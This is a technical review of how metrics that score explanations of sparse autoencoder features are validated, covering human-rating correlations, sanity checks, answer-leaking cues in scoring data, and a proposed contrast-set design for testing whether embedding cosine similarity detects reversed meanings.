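Researchers mainly test a metric by comparing its scores with human judgements of the same items or by applying it to cases with a known answer. For instance, a metric that grades explanations should give a feature's own explanation a higher score than one taken from another feature. Human judgements can cover anything people understand, but they include people's mistakes. Tests with known answers avoid this problem but can reveal only the errors their designer thought of.

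Almost all existing tests are of metrics that measure faithfulness by checking an explanation against texts. These tests are relevant here because one of the metrics uses embeddings, and because a judge of agreement could easily have the same faults that the tests found.

### Human ratings of explanations against texts

Paulo and colleagues compared five automatic scores with human ratings. People rated how well an explanation fit a text, from 1 ("Explanation not related to the text") to 4 ("Explanation describes the activation of the tokens"). The ratings covered 81 explanations and 700 texts, with at least five texts per explanation. The Spearman correlation measures how similarly two scores rank the same items. It is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if there is no relation.

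| Score | What the scorer does with the explanation | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit it | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation | Uses it to predict the feature's activation on every token | 0.60 | $3,600 or $18,700 |
| Detection | Uses it to decide whether a text activates the feature | 0.59 | $588 |
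| Surprisal | Uses it to predict the words of the text | 0.34 | Not given |
| Embedding | Compares its embedding with the text's | 0.32 | $50 |

The costs assume 100 texts per feature, with Llama 70B as the scorer for every method except embedding scoring. Simulation costs less when it predicts all the tokens at once, but this requires probabilities that the providers of the best closed models don't reveal. Predicting one token at a time costs $18,700 with Llama 70B, or $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

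With only 81 explanations, the correlations are imprecise. Rough 95% intervals are 0.1 to 0.5 for embedding scoring and 0.55 to 0.8 for fuzzing, so the difference is probably real. But the rating scale may favour fuzzing, because the top rating requires the explanation to describe which tokens are active, and fuzzing tests nearly the same thing.

Embedding scoring judges whole texts, as detection does. Across 800 explanations, its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with detection scores but only 0.28 with simulation scores. Scores for whole texts can differ greatly from scores for individual words. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "is" in phrases like "this is technically correct syntax" and is explained as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The explanation's fuzzing score is 0.9, because the marked verbs fit it. Its detection score is 0.43, slightly worse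 than guessing, because nearly any text contains such a verb. A larger encoder with 7 billion parameters didn't improve embedding scores much, so encoder size is probably not the main limitation.

The correlation of 0.32 is also weak evidence about whether cosine similarity can compare two explanations, because the test compared explanations with texts that activate the feature. These are different kinds of writing, which makes their cosine hard to interpret. Cosine similarity might work better on two explanations, since they have a similar length and style. But two explanations of the same feature usually share a topic, which encoders detect best, so their cosine might be high even when they disagree. The test doesn't show which effect is stronger.

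Language models that judge explanations against texts have also matched human judgments in some checks. *C2R* (2026), which presents a method for training SAEs, uses GPT-5-mini to predict from an explanation whether a feature will activate on a new text. It reports that this judge matched people 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, the correlation is more informative, because one answer must have been so common that a judge that always gave it would match people about 95% of the time.

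Gur-Arieh and colleagues had three graduate students and a language model decide, for each of 100 features, which of three sets of texts matched the feature's description. They then tested statistically whether the model could stand in for a human annotator, with some allowance in the model's favour. The model passed against all three students.

### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 metrics on cases with known answers and observed that nearly all of them compare two lists with one entry per input. The list $a$ contains the neuron's activations, and the list $c$ contains labels that are 1 if the explanation fits the input and 0 if it doesn't. The labels may come from people, a labelled dataset or a language model.

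The introductory example is a neuron that activates on pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron activates on the first three. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the explanation. Precision is the share of fitting images that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

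| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Only IoU picks out the correct explanation.

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for these metrics. The missing labels test starts with a correct explanation and randomly changes half of its 1s to 0s, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test randomly adds 1s until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. A metric passes if its score drops noticeably on more than 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

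They also ran a second kind of test on neurons whose function is known, such as those in the final layer of a classifier. There a metric has to score correct pairs of neuron and explanation above incorrect ones. Guessing gets about 0 and a perfect metric gets 1. These are the results for seven of the metrics, with the sanity checks on real neurons:

| Metric | Score drops with missing labels | Score drops with extra labels | Known neurons |
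| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Only five metrics passed: correlation, cosine, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation passes if the inputs are a fair sample, but oversampling the strongest activations makes it resemble recall. OpenAI's original neuron project oversampled in this way, scoring explanations on a mixture of the most activating texts and random ones (last row of the table).

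The cosine in this table compares the lists $a$ and $c$, which have one component per input, such as an image or a text. This differs from the cosine that AdaCS and DECODE use. No encoder turns an explanation into a vector here, so the good result is not evidence that cosine similarity between text embeddings works. Oikarinen and colleagues also have reservations about their own version because it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

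The failure of AUROC, by contrast, does bear on embedding scoring, which reports an AUROC of the same form. Suppose that a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 texts. A correct explanation labels exactly those 10 and gets an AUROC of 1. An explanation that is too broad labels 10 more. With yes-or-no labels, AUROC is the average of recall and the share of inactive texts that the explanation correctly excludes, so the broad explanation gets

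$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{9980}{9990}\right) \approx 0.9995$$

If a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 texts and an explanation matches those 10 plus 10 wrong ones, the explanation's IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. AUROC hardly changes, because the wrong texts are a tiny share of the 9,990 inactive ones. The 100 random texts used in embedding scoring would include at least one of the 10 wrong texts only about 10% of the time. Such cases are normal for SAE features, which are active on very few texts.

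Neither sanity check covers reversals. "The user deceives the assistant" and "the assistant deceives the user" would apply to almost entirely different texts, rather than one applying to a subset of the other's. Any of the five metrics that passed should therefore penalise the reversed explanation heavily, provided that the labels are right and the dataset contains both kinds of deception. If the encoder or language model that supplies the labels confuses the two, even the best metric will give the wrong score.

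Other known-answer tests check whether a metric distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for SAEs trained on image models. Only two of the metrics they evaluated made the distinction reliably. Both were their own, designed around human-annotated concepts and pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. The other metrics' failure is informative, but the success of these two is unsurprising because their designers also chose the test.

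### High scores without the explanation

A test item can reveal its own answer. Chen examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In a text that activates the feature, the software marks the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the text's peak. In a non-activating text, it marks random tokens, and the number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, including weakly active ones. Non-activating texts therefore have more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in activating texts.

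A rule that only counts marks scored 0.969 in balanced accuracy, while language models given the explanation scored 0.838. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Chen gave the rule the exact number of marks on the non-activating texts. A version that used only a feature's unlabelled items scored 0.905. On another 500 features, with the rule fixed in advance, this version scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844.

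Chen found similar cues in other scoring data:

- **Position.** Neuronpedia cuts its stored texts for these features to 17 tokens around the peak, so 91% of the activating ones peak on the ninth token. Predicting activity on that token and nowhere else gives a simulation score of 0.732.
- **Order.** OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five most activating texts first. Predicting activity on those five texts and nowhere else gives 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the explanation. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it couldn't have exploited it.

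The presence of easy cues doesn't prove that the scorers relied on them. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that both kinds of text had the same distribution of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so Llama evidently wasn't counting marks. The evidence is less clear for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating text if the central token had no mark, though such texts may simply be harder to judge. Chen also didn't find that the cues had put published rankings of features in the wrong order. The problem is with the absolute scores, because 0.84 is less impressive when counting marks alone scores 0.97.

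To find out whether a score depends on the explanation at all, one can use a shuffled-explanation control. The scorer judges the same texts twice, first with the feature's own explanation and then with one that belongs to another feature. If the score stays the same, it can't be evidence about the explanation. Chen combined this control with the simple rules. Let $S(e)$ be the score with the real explanation, $S(\tilde e)$ the score with a shuffled one, and $S_{\text{rule}}$ the best score of any rule that ignores the explanation. The score counts as evidence about the explanation only if

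$$S(e) > S_{\text{rule}} \quad\text{and}\quad S(\tilde e) \le S_{\text{rule}}$$

Chen then cut new texts at random positions, which removes the position cue, and tried two scorers on 49 features. Both models were clearly using the explanations. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between given options instead of writing text, averaged a simulation score of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

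A scorer can pass the control without using the whole explanation. A shuffled explanation normally has a different topic, as PRISM's random descriptions do, so a scorer that uses only the topic would still do much worse with it. Embedding scoring passes a similar test, yet it has the weakest correlation with human ratings. The control would be harder to pass if the replacement explanation had the same topic but made a different claim.

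### Similar explanations with different scores

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) directly measured the cosine similarity between explanations. They explained and scored SAE features from the models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the process at a time. They used four collections of text, five random draws of activating texts, two explainers, and three paraphrases of each explanation.

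They measured the reliability of a score by the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the variance between features with the variance within a feature when the conditions change:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score. Near 0, knowing which feature it is tells one almost nothing about the score, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. Each cell gives the result for Pythia and then for Apertus:

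| What changes | Mean cosine between explanations | ICC of simulation | ICC of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Random draw | 0.89, 0.88 | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| Explainer | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Text collection | 0.84, 0.82 | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |

The cosine similarity between explanations stayed between 0.82 and 0.95 in every condition, while reliability ranged from good to non-existent. The random draw had the second-highest cosine but the worst ICC for simulation. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers can't use the similarity of explanations as a quick check on whether scores are stable.

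Their most striking example is feature 2208 of the Pythia SAE. The five draws produced nearly identical explanations, with an average cosine of 0.964:

| Draw | Explanation | Simulation score | Average over all features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| 1 | The same | 0.729 | 0.273 |
| 2 | The same, but ending in "mathematical problem" | 0.498 | 0.522 |
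| 3 | The same as draw 0 | −0.008 | 0.081 |
| 4 | "Mathematical equations and algebraic expressions, often involving multiple variables" | −0.177 | −0.124 |

This result can be read as either a failure or a success of cosine similarity. It is a failure if cosine similarity should have predicted that the simulation scores would disagree. But the explanations do agree, so a measure of agreement should be high, and on that reading the problem is in the simulation scores.

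The second reading fits the evidence better. Draws 0, 1 and 3 have the same explanation word for word, at least as printed, so no comparison of the texts could have predicted their different scores (0.251, 0.729 and −0.008). The detection score was 0.650 in all five draws. The average simulation score across all features also rose and fell from draw to draw (last column of the table), and the averages for Apertus followed almost the same pattern (0.151, 0.205, 0.459, 0.085 and −0.128). Much of the change therefore didn't come from the wording of one feature's explanation. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute it to the texts used for scoring. Their conclusion about stability checks is still right, since a high cosine doesn't guarantee a stable score, but that isn't a reason to distrust cosine similarity as a judge of agreement.

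A different feature gives a better reason. For feature 4081 of the Apertus SAE, the four text collections led to these explanations:

- "Titles, headings, or introductory sentences that summarize"
- "This feature activates at the end of a phrase"
- "Passive voice constructions where an action is performed 'by'"
- "Assembly language source code, particularly comments"

Van der Ben and colleagues see no obvious common concept here, yet the average cosine is 0.814, only 0.01 below the average for all features in the same condition. The encoder, E5-small-v2, belongs to a family that gives high cosines to almost any pair of texts, and the study doesn't report the cosine between explanations of unrelated features. Without that baseline, 0.814 could mean no similarity at all. If so, the average of 0.824 would mean that explanations from different text collections usually have little in common, and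 the statement that similarity "remains high" would be wrong.

The paraphrases offer a rough test with a known answer. A language model wrote them with instructions to keep exactly the same meaning, so their cosines should be higher than those between two explainers, who may disagree, and they are. If the cosines follow a bell curve, the reported averages and spreads imply that a paraphrase pair scores higher than a pair from different explainers about 96% of the time for Pythia, and more often for Apertus. But some of the explainers' pairs probably agree too, and the paraphrases may have kept many of the original words. The test also includes no explanations whose meaning was deliberately reversed, so it can't show whether paraphrases would score higher than those.

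Fuzzing did poorly in this study, although it had the highest correlation with human judgments in Paulo and colleagues' work. Its ICC was 0.24 for Pythia and 0.27 for Apertus even when only the wording of the explanation changed. Van der Ben and colleagues infer that fuzzing scores depend on wording instead of meaning. Another possible cause is that their version of fuzzing hardly worked. Its average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where chance is 0.5, while Paulo and colleagues got medians of about 0.76. If every feature scores close to chance, the ICC has few real differences between features to detect.

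### Similarity between explanations and human judgement

None of these studies compares embedding similarity with people's judgments of whether two explanations agree, and there seems to be no published study that does.

Lee and colleagues report both AdaCS and human ratings, but the raters judged how well each explanation fitted a neuron's activations, not how well it matched the reference explanation that AdaCS uses. The two measures can therefore be compared only by how they rank the five prompts. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the rank correlation between AdaCS and the human ratings is 0.9. A random ranking of five items would produce a correlation at least that high about 4% of the time, so this is weak evidence that average similarity tracks average quality.

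For the puzzles with known answers, the rank correlation is 0.6 with GPT-3.5 and 0.3 with GPT-4. We can conclude very little from the GPT-4 figure because the raters had no statistically significant preference among its prompts. None of these numbers applies to individual pairs of explanations.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compared cosine similarity with human judgements of similarity for sets of examples that activate a neuron. It found a higher correlation when it averaged the embeddings in each set before comparing them. Averaging helps to summarise what several examples share, but comparing single explanations is a different problem because an explanation's meaning may depend on one word.

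The closest test on sentences comes from research on how people describe objects to each other. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), people voted on which of two pairs of descriptions was more similar in meaning. OpenAI's Ada embeddings matched the votes 83.6% of the time, compared with 66.1% for SBERT, a family of sentence encoders, and 64.8% for CLIP. The gap between Ada and SBERT also suggests that the choice of encoder matters.

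The result is encouraging for AdaCS, which uses an Ada model, but the scoring may overrate some encoders. When people voted that two pairs were equally similar, the scoring counted an encoder as correct if its two cosines differed by less than 0.1. An encoder whose cosines all lie in a narrow range will nearly always meet this condition, even if it measures similarity poorly. Descriptions of objects also rarely involve deception or intent, so an encoder could do well on them and still fail on the explanations that matter most for safety.

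## How would a contrast set for explanations be built?

Researchers would need pairs of explanations already known to agree or disagree to test directly whether cosine similarity can judge agreement. They could create these pairs by making small edits to an explanation, some that change its claim and some that don't. A collection of such edits is a contrast set, and nobody seems to have published one for feature explanations. The closest precedent in interpretability is the sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues, but those test measures of faithfulness, not agreement. Language model research offers better precedents, because researchers in that field have often had to test whether a program detects a small change in meaning.

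### Small edits that change the answer

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "contrast set" in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They were worried that models could score well by using shortcuts. In one dataset for deciding whether one sentence implies another, the word "cat" almost never appears in pairs where the first sentence implies the second, so a model can gain accuracy by reacting to that word. Test items from the same source have the same gap, so they can't reveal the shortcut. Gardner and colleagues therefore had experts slightly edit existing test items, usually in ways that changed the correct answer. For example, a true caption about two chow dogs facing each other becomes false if "dogs" is changed to "cats" or "two" to "three".

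If $C(x)$ is the contrast set around an item $x$, a model is consistent on it only if its prediction $\hat{y}$ is right for every member:

$$\hat{y}(x') = y' \quad \text{for all } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

They built contrast sets for ten datasets. On questions about numbers in a passage, a strong model's score fell from 79.9 on the original items to 54.2 on the edited ones, and it was consistent on only 39% of the sets. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. On the four datasets where people took the same test, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2, so the models' drop can't be explained only by the edited items being harder for everyone.

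Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed a broader system called CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*. A tester goes through a list of abilities, such as handling negation or telling who did what to whom, and writes up to three kinds of test for each: simple cases with known answers, edits that should leave the model's answer unchanged, and edits that should move it in a known direction.

One of their tasks was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, which is close to deciding whether two explanations agree. They tested RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, after training on this task had brought it to 91% accuracy on the usual benchmark:

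| Pair of questions | Right answer | RoBERTa's error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" / "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" | Different | 100% |
| "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | Same | 98.6% |
| How to become "a person who is not biased" / how to become "a biased person" | Different | 0% |
| How to become "a positive person" / how to become "a person who is not negative" | Same | 88.6% |

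The last two rows matter most for designing a new test. RoBERTa seems to have treated "not" as a sign that two questions differ, which gave it a perfect score on simple negations and a very poor one on double negatives. A judge with the same habit would score well on a contrast set that contained only reversals, so the set also needs edits that contain the same cues but keep the claim.

### Same words, different meaning

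Reversals with high word overlap are rare in ordinary collections of paraphrases. Among 400,000 pairs of Quora questions, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found only about 1,000 that use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model trained on such data can learn to treat sentences with the same words as having the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues' dataset, *PAWS*, supplies the missing cases, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They built it by using a program to swap words of the same kind within a sentence, which mostly changed the meaning, and by translating sentences into German and back, which mostly preserved it.

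BERT was over 90% accurate on ordinary Quora pairs and 33% accurate on the Quora part of *PAWS*. About 31% of the pairs in that part are paraphrases, so a model that labeled every pair a paraphrase would have scored almost as well.

*PAWS* contains only pairs with high word overlap. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) instead collected paraphrases that share as few words as possible. A test of a similarity score needs both kinds of pairs, as well as pairs that have opposite meanings and share few words, so Frias crossed meaning (same or reversed) with wording (close or distant) in a 2×2 design.

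Machine translation offers the closest parallel to AdaCS, because many of its metrics compare a translation with a human reference. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) assembled *ACES*, a set of 36,476 examples that covers 68 kinds of error. Each example gives the metric a better and a worse translation. If the reference is "I hated every bit of school!", for instance, the better one has "loathed" and the worse one "loved". The score is

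$$\tau = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses}}$$

where a win means that the better translation scored higher, so the share of wins is $(1+\tau)/2$.

In one part of *ACES*, the worse translation shares most of its words with the reference but means something else. Metrics that use a reference averaged a $\tau$ of 0.05 there, so they ranked the better translation higher 52.5% of the time. Amrhein and colleagues also compared two correct versions of the better translation, one that copies a word from the reference and one that uses a synonym. In three sets of examples, using the synonym lowered $\tau$ by 0.22 to 0.44, or 11 to 22 percentage points of accuracy.

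A test can also make metrics look better than they are. For *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) took translations into English and damaged each in exactly one way, which gave 31,000 examples of 35 kinds of damage. If $r$ is the reference, $t$ the translation and $t'$ the damaged version, they counted how often the score $S(r,t)$ exceeds $S(r,t')$. They also measured sensitivity, the size of the drop relative to the drop for an empty string:

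$$z = \frac{S(r,t) - S(r,t')}{S(r,t) - S(r,\text{empty})}$$

Anschütz and colleagues used this scale to measure how little an encoder reacts to negation. BERTScore ranked the damaged version lower 98% of the time, but a wrong number lowered the score by only 0.044 on this scale, while putting the sentence in lower case lowered it by 0.33. The high accuracy is possible because the damaged version is compared only with the sentence it came from. The results from *ACES* suggest that it would often score higher than a correct translation with different wording.

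Li and colleagues used Sentence Smith to test whether 29 encoders rate a paraphrase as closer to the original sentence than an edited version. Some paraphrases came from *PAWS* and share most of their words with the original (an average word-count similarity of 0.9). Others were written by ChatGPT and share far fewer (0.4). LaBSE, the encoder that later did best on swapped roles in *ALEE*, scored 0.97 with the *PAWS* paraphrases, the highest of all 29, but only 0.54 with ChatGPT's. Every other encoder also did worse with ChatGPT's. The two sets use different original sentences, so wording may not explain the whole drop. But a single score that doesn't control for wording is weak evidence of how an encoder would do on explanations.

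### A procedure for feature explanations

Nobody has yet tried the procedure proposed below. It applies Frias's 2×2 design to explanations and takes its safeguards from the other precedents.

1. Sample stored explanations of real features. Each one becomes an anchor.
2. Write four variants of each anchor. Two keep its claim and two change it, and each of these pairs has one variant in close wording and one in distant wording.
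3. At each level of wording, give the same-claim and different-claim variants equal word overlap with the anchor. Don't run any encoder while doing this.
4. Ask people who didn't write the variants whether each makes the same claim as its anchor, and drop the items on which they disagree.
5. Set aside all the items by at least one writer until the encoder, the threshold and everything else are fixed.
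6. Compare same-claim with different-claim variants only within each level of wording.

The first step is hard because most labels name a topic, and a topic can't be reversed. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they built *PAWS*, where only about 3% of candidate sentences produced a usable swap. It would make sense to draw a random sample of labels first and record what share can be reversed. A second sample could then target labels that contain an agent, a motive or a judgement. The random sample is needed to tell how typical those targeted labels are.

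Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts on the task write the edits, which here would mean interpretability researchers. They also warn against looking at a model's outputs while writing, because the edits then drift towards that model's weaknesses. A language model could produce first drafts, and Sentence Smith shows that even a fully automatic method can change meaning reliably. In a check of 200 of its sentences, two annotators found that 98 to 100% had a different meaning from the original. But they judged 34 to 45% less fluent, so awkward phrasing could reveal which variants are reversals. The four variants of an anchor are more likely to read alike if the same person writes them all.

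Writers can't reliably match word overlap without measuring it. In the first corpus Frias wrote by hand, two groups of pairs that should have had the same overlap averaged 0.72 and 0.52, so Frias had to replace the corpus. A script that counts shared words as each variant is written would reveal such a mismatch early.

*PAWS* provides a tested method for labeling the pairs. Five people judged each pair yes or no, and Zhang and colleagues used only pairs on which at least four agreed. Even before this filter, individual answers matched the majority 92 to 95% of the time. Explanations may be harder to label, since a term like "deception" is vaguer than "a flight from New York". The raters should see the pairs in random order, without any hint of which variant the writer meant as a reversal.

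The fifth step guards against habits of wording. Frias's combination of cosine and word overlap fell from 0.75 to chance on text from a separate writing session, and a random split of one session's items might not have revealed the drop. Wording would probably vary even more between two people than between two sessions by the same person.

### One item in full

Take the anchor "text where the assistant deceives the user". Its four variants could be:

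| | Close wording | Distant wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same claim | "passages where the assistant deceives the user" | "an AI telling lies to whoever it is talking with" |
| Different claim | "passages where the user deceives the assistant" | "a person telling lies to an AI they are talking with" |
| Token Jaccard with the anchor | 5/7 | 0 |

The anchor has six distinct words, because "the" appears twice. Each close variant also has six, sharing five with the anchor and adding "passages". Their Jaccard similarity to the anchor is therefore $5/7 \approx 0.71$, about the same as for a typical reversal in Frias's corpus. The distant variants share no words with the anchor.

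The same-claim variant needs the change from "text" to "passages". Without it, the variant would be identical to the anchor and their cosine would be exactly 1, so the judge couldn't get the comparison wrong.

The distant variants aren't perfect paraphrases, because someone can deceive without lying and "AI" is broader than "assistant". But both variants make the same two substitutions, so this looseness gives neither an advantage. They differ mainly in who lies to whom.

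The close variants have a subtler flaw. The reversal changes the order of "assistant" and "user" and the same-claim variant doesn't, so a judge could pass by tracking word order without understanding roles. Passive sentences fix this:

- Same claim: "passages where the user is deceived by the assistant"
- Different claim: "passages where the assistant is deceived by the user"

Both variants have a Jaccard similarity of 4/10 with the anchor. Now the different-claim variant keeps the anchor's noun order, so a judge that relied on order would choose wrongly. If half the items about agency were active and half passive, such a judge would score about 50%.

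The same kind of matching works for the other differences that matter for safety. These are possible close variants:

| Difference | Anchor | Same claim | Different claim | Jaccard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polarity | "the assistant refuses a dangerous request" | "the assistant does not grant a dangerous request" | "the assistant does not refuse a dangerous request" | 5/9 |
| Intent | "the assistant misstates a fact by mistake" | "the assistant misstates a fact by accident" | "the assistant misstates a fact by design" | 6/8 |
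| Stance | "advice encouraging reckless schemes" | "advice promoting reckless schemes" | "advice discouraging reckless schemes" | 3/5 |
| Strength | "rules the assistant must follow" | "rules the assistant is obliged to follow" | "rules the assistant is free to follow" | 4/8 |
| Role in the model | "detects unsafe code" | "recognises unsafe code" | "produces unsafe code" | 2/4 |

Both variants in the polarity row contain "not", so a judge with RoBERTa's tendency couldn't use the word to tell them apart. The strength row shows how the matching constrains the writer. "Rules the assistant may follow" is a more natural reversal, but its Jaccard of 4/6 wouldn't match that of the same-claim variant.

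Jaccard is a crude measure of wording because it treats "refuse" and "refuses" as unrelated words and gives "the" as much weight as "deceives". Researchers could check whether the results hold when they match word stems or strings of characters instead of whole words.

### Scoring

Suppose an encoder gives the worked item these cosines with its anchor (the numbers are invented):

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
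| --- | --- | --- |
| Same claim | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Different claim | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The encoder is right about the close variants and wrong about the distant ones. The simplest measure, paired accuracy, is the share of items on which the same-claim variant wins. For $n$ anchors $a_i$ with same-claim variants $s_i$ and different-claim variants $d_i$ at one level of wording, it is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\cos(a_i, s_i) > \cos(a_i, d_i)\big]$$

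The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure, as in *ACES* and *DEMETR*. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. Gardner's consistency metric would count an item as correct only if the encoder is right at both levels, so this item would fail.

AUROC is stricter than paired accuracy because it also compares variants of different anchors. Suppose one anchor has cosines of 0.95 (same claim) and 0.90 (different claim), and another has 0.85 and 0.80. The encoder ranks both items correctly, so its paired accuracy is 1. But the second anchor's same-claim variant (0.85) scores below the first anchor's different-claim variant (0.90), so the AUROC is only 3/4. A tool like DECODE applies one threshold to every feature, so AUROC is more relevant to it. Paired accuracy is enough for someone who only wants to know which of two explanations is closer to a third.

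Neither measure should mix the levels of wording, or it will repeat the flaw of Frias's naive test. Researchers could still report separately how often a close reversal scores higher than a distant paraphrase (0.94 versus 0.78 in the invented example), because people who revise an explanation by changing one word will encounter such cases.

Each item should also have a tag for its type of difference. Gardner and colleagues recommend tagging items while writing the edits, because sorting errors into types afterwards is less reliable. Difficulty can vary by type. In Li and colleagues' English test, encoders failed on 31% of antonyms, 29% of negations and 21% of swapped roles. *ALEE* used the same kinds of edit with translations and found negation the easiest, so the order of difficulty on explanations is hard to predict.

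It would also help to give each anchor a fifth variant, the explanation of a randomly chosen feature. Almost any encoder should rank it last. Amrhein and colleagues deliberately kept easy examples in *ACES* because a new metric can do worse on cases that older ones handled well. The random explanations would also supply the baseline cosine similarity missing from studies such as Van der Ben and colleagues'.

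### How many items are enough?

A paired accuracy of $A$ measured on $n$ items has a 95% interval that extends about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

in each direction. The table gives this margin for a score of 0.75. The AUROC column uses the Hanley–McNeil approximation, a standard formula that treats all the variants as independent.

| Items | Margin for paired accuracy | Margin for AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
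| 10 | ±0.27 | ±0.22 |
| 50 | ±0.12 | ±0.10 |
| 100 | ±0.08 | ±0.07 |
| 200 | ±0.06 | ±0.05 |
| 400 | ±0.04 | ±0.03 |

Ten items are far too few, as Frias's audit illustrates. For closely worded instructions, the encoder in the audited software had an AUROC of 0.32, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.57. An interval that wide means the encoder might have ranked nearly everything backwards or done slightly better than chance.

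Variants that share an anchor aren't independent, so resampling whole items gives a better interval. Each resample draws $n$ anchors at random with replacement and recomputes the score. After a few thousand resamples, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Reporting results separately for each type of difference requires a much larger set. A margin of error of ±0.10 requires about 75 items per type, so six types need 450 anchors and 1,800 variants. Gardner and colleagues' edits mostly took one to three minutes each. At that rate, writing the variants would take 30 to 90 hours, and probably more because distant paraphrases take longer than small edits. Raters for *PAWS* needed about 24 seconds per answer, so collecting five answers for each variant would add 60 hours. The total is a few weeks of work for one person.

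Holding out one writer in three leaves 150 items for the final test. The margin of error is then about ±0.07 overall but ±0.17 for a single type. Reliable results by type on held-out text would require a held-out part as large as the rest.

Comparing two encoders takes fewer items than these margins suggest, because both are tested on the same items. Suppose they differ on 60 of the 450 items, with the first right on 40 and the second on 20. Their accuracies are less than five points apart, so their separate intervals could easily overlap. But if the encoders were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 2% of the time.

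### Would any explainer write these?

Two explainers working separately rarely produce sentences that differ by one word, so the close variants may test a case that seldom occurs. The distant variants are more realistic in this respect, which is one reason to report results for the two levels separately.

Researchers would also need to compare the artificial items with natural ones. They could take a few hundred pairs of explanations that different explainers wrote for the same feature, have raters decide which pairs agree, and check whether the encoders rank in the same order as on the contrast set. Results from Li and colleagues give some reason to expect the same order. They normally kept only edits that clearly contradict the original. When they switched to subtler edits, the ranking of the encoders hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.91), even though the two sets shared no items.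 Those edits were still artificial, however, so the result is only suggestive about natural pairs.

Some reversals would be descriptions that no explainer would produce. A feature for "advice discouraging reckless schemes" is easy to imagine, but one for "obituaries that celebrate a birth" is not. Michail and colleagues argue that an odd sentence is still a valid test because its meaning has changed, but such a test may be too easy, like some of the swaps in *ALEE*. Raters could therefore judge whether each variant, seen on its own, is a plausible description of a feature. If only one of the two variants at a level is plausible, the item should be dropped.

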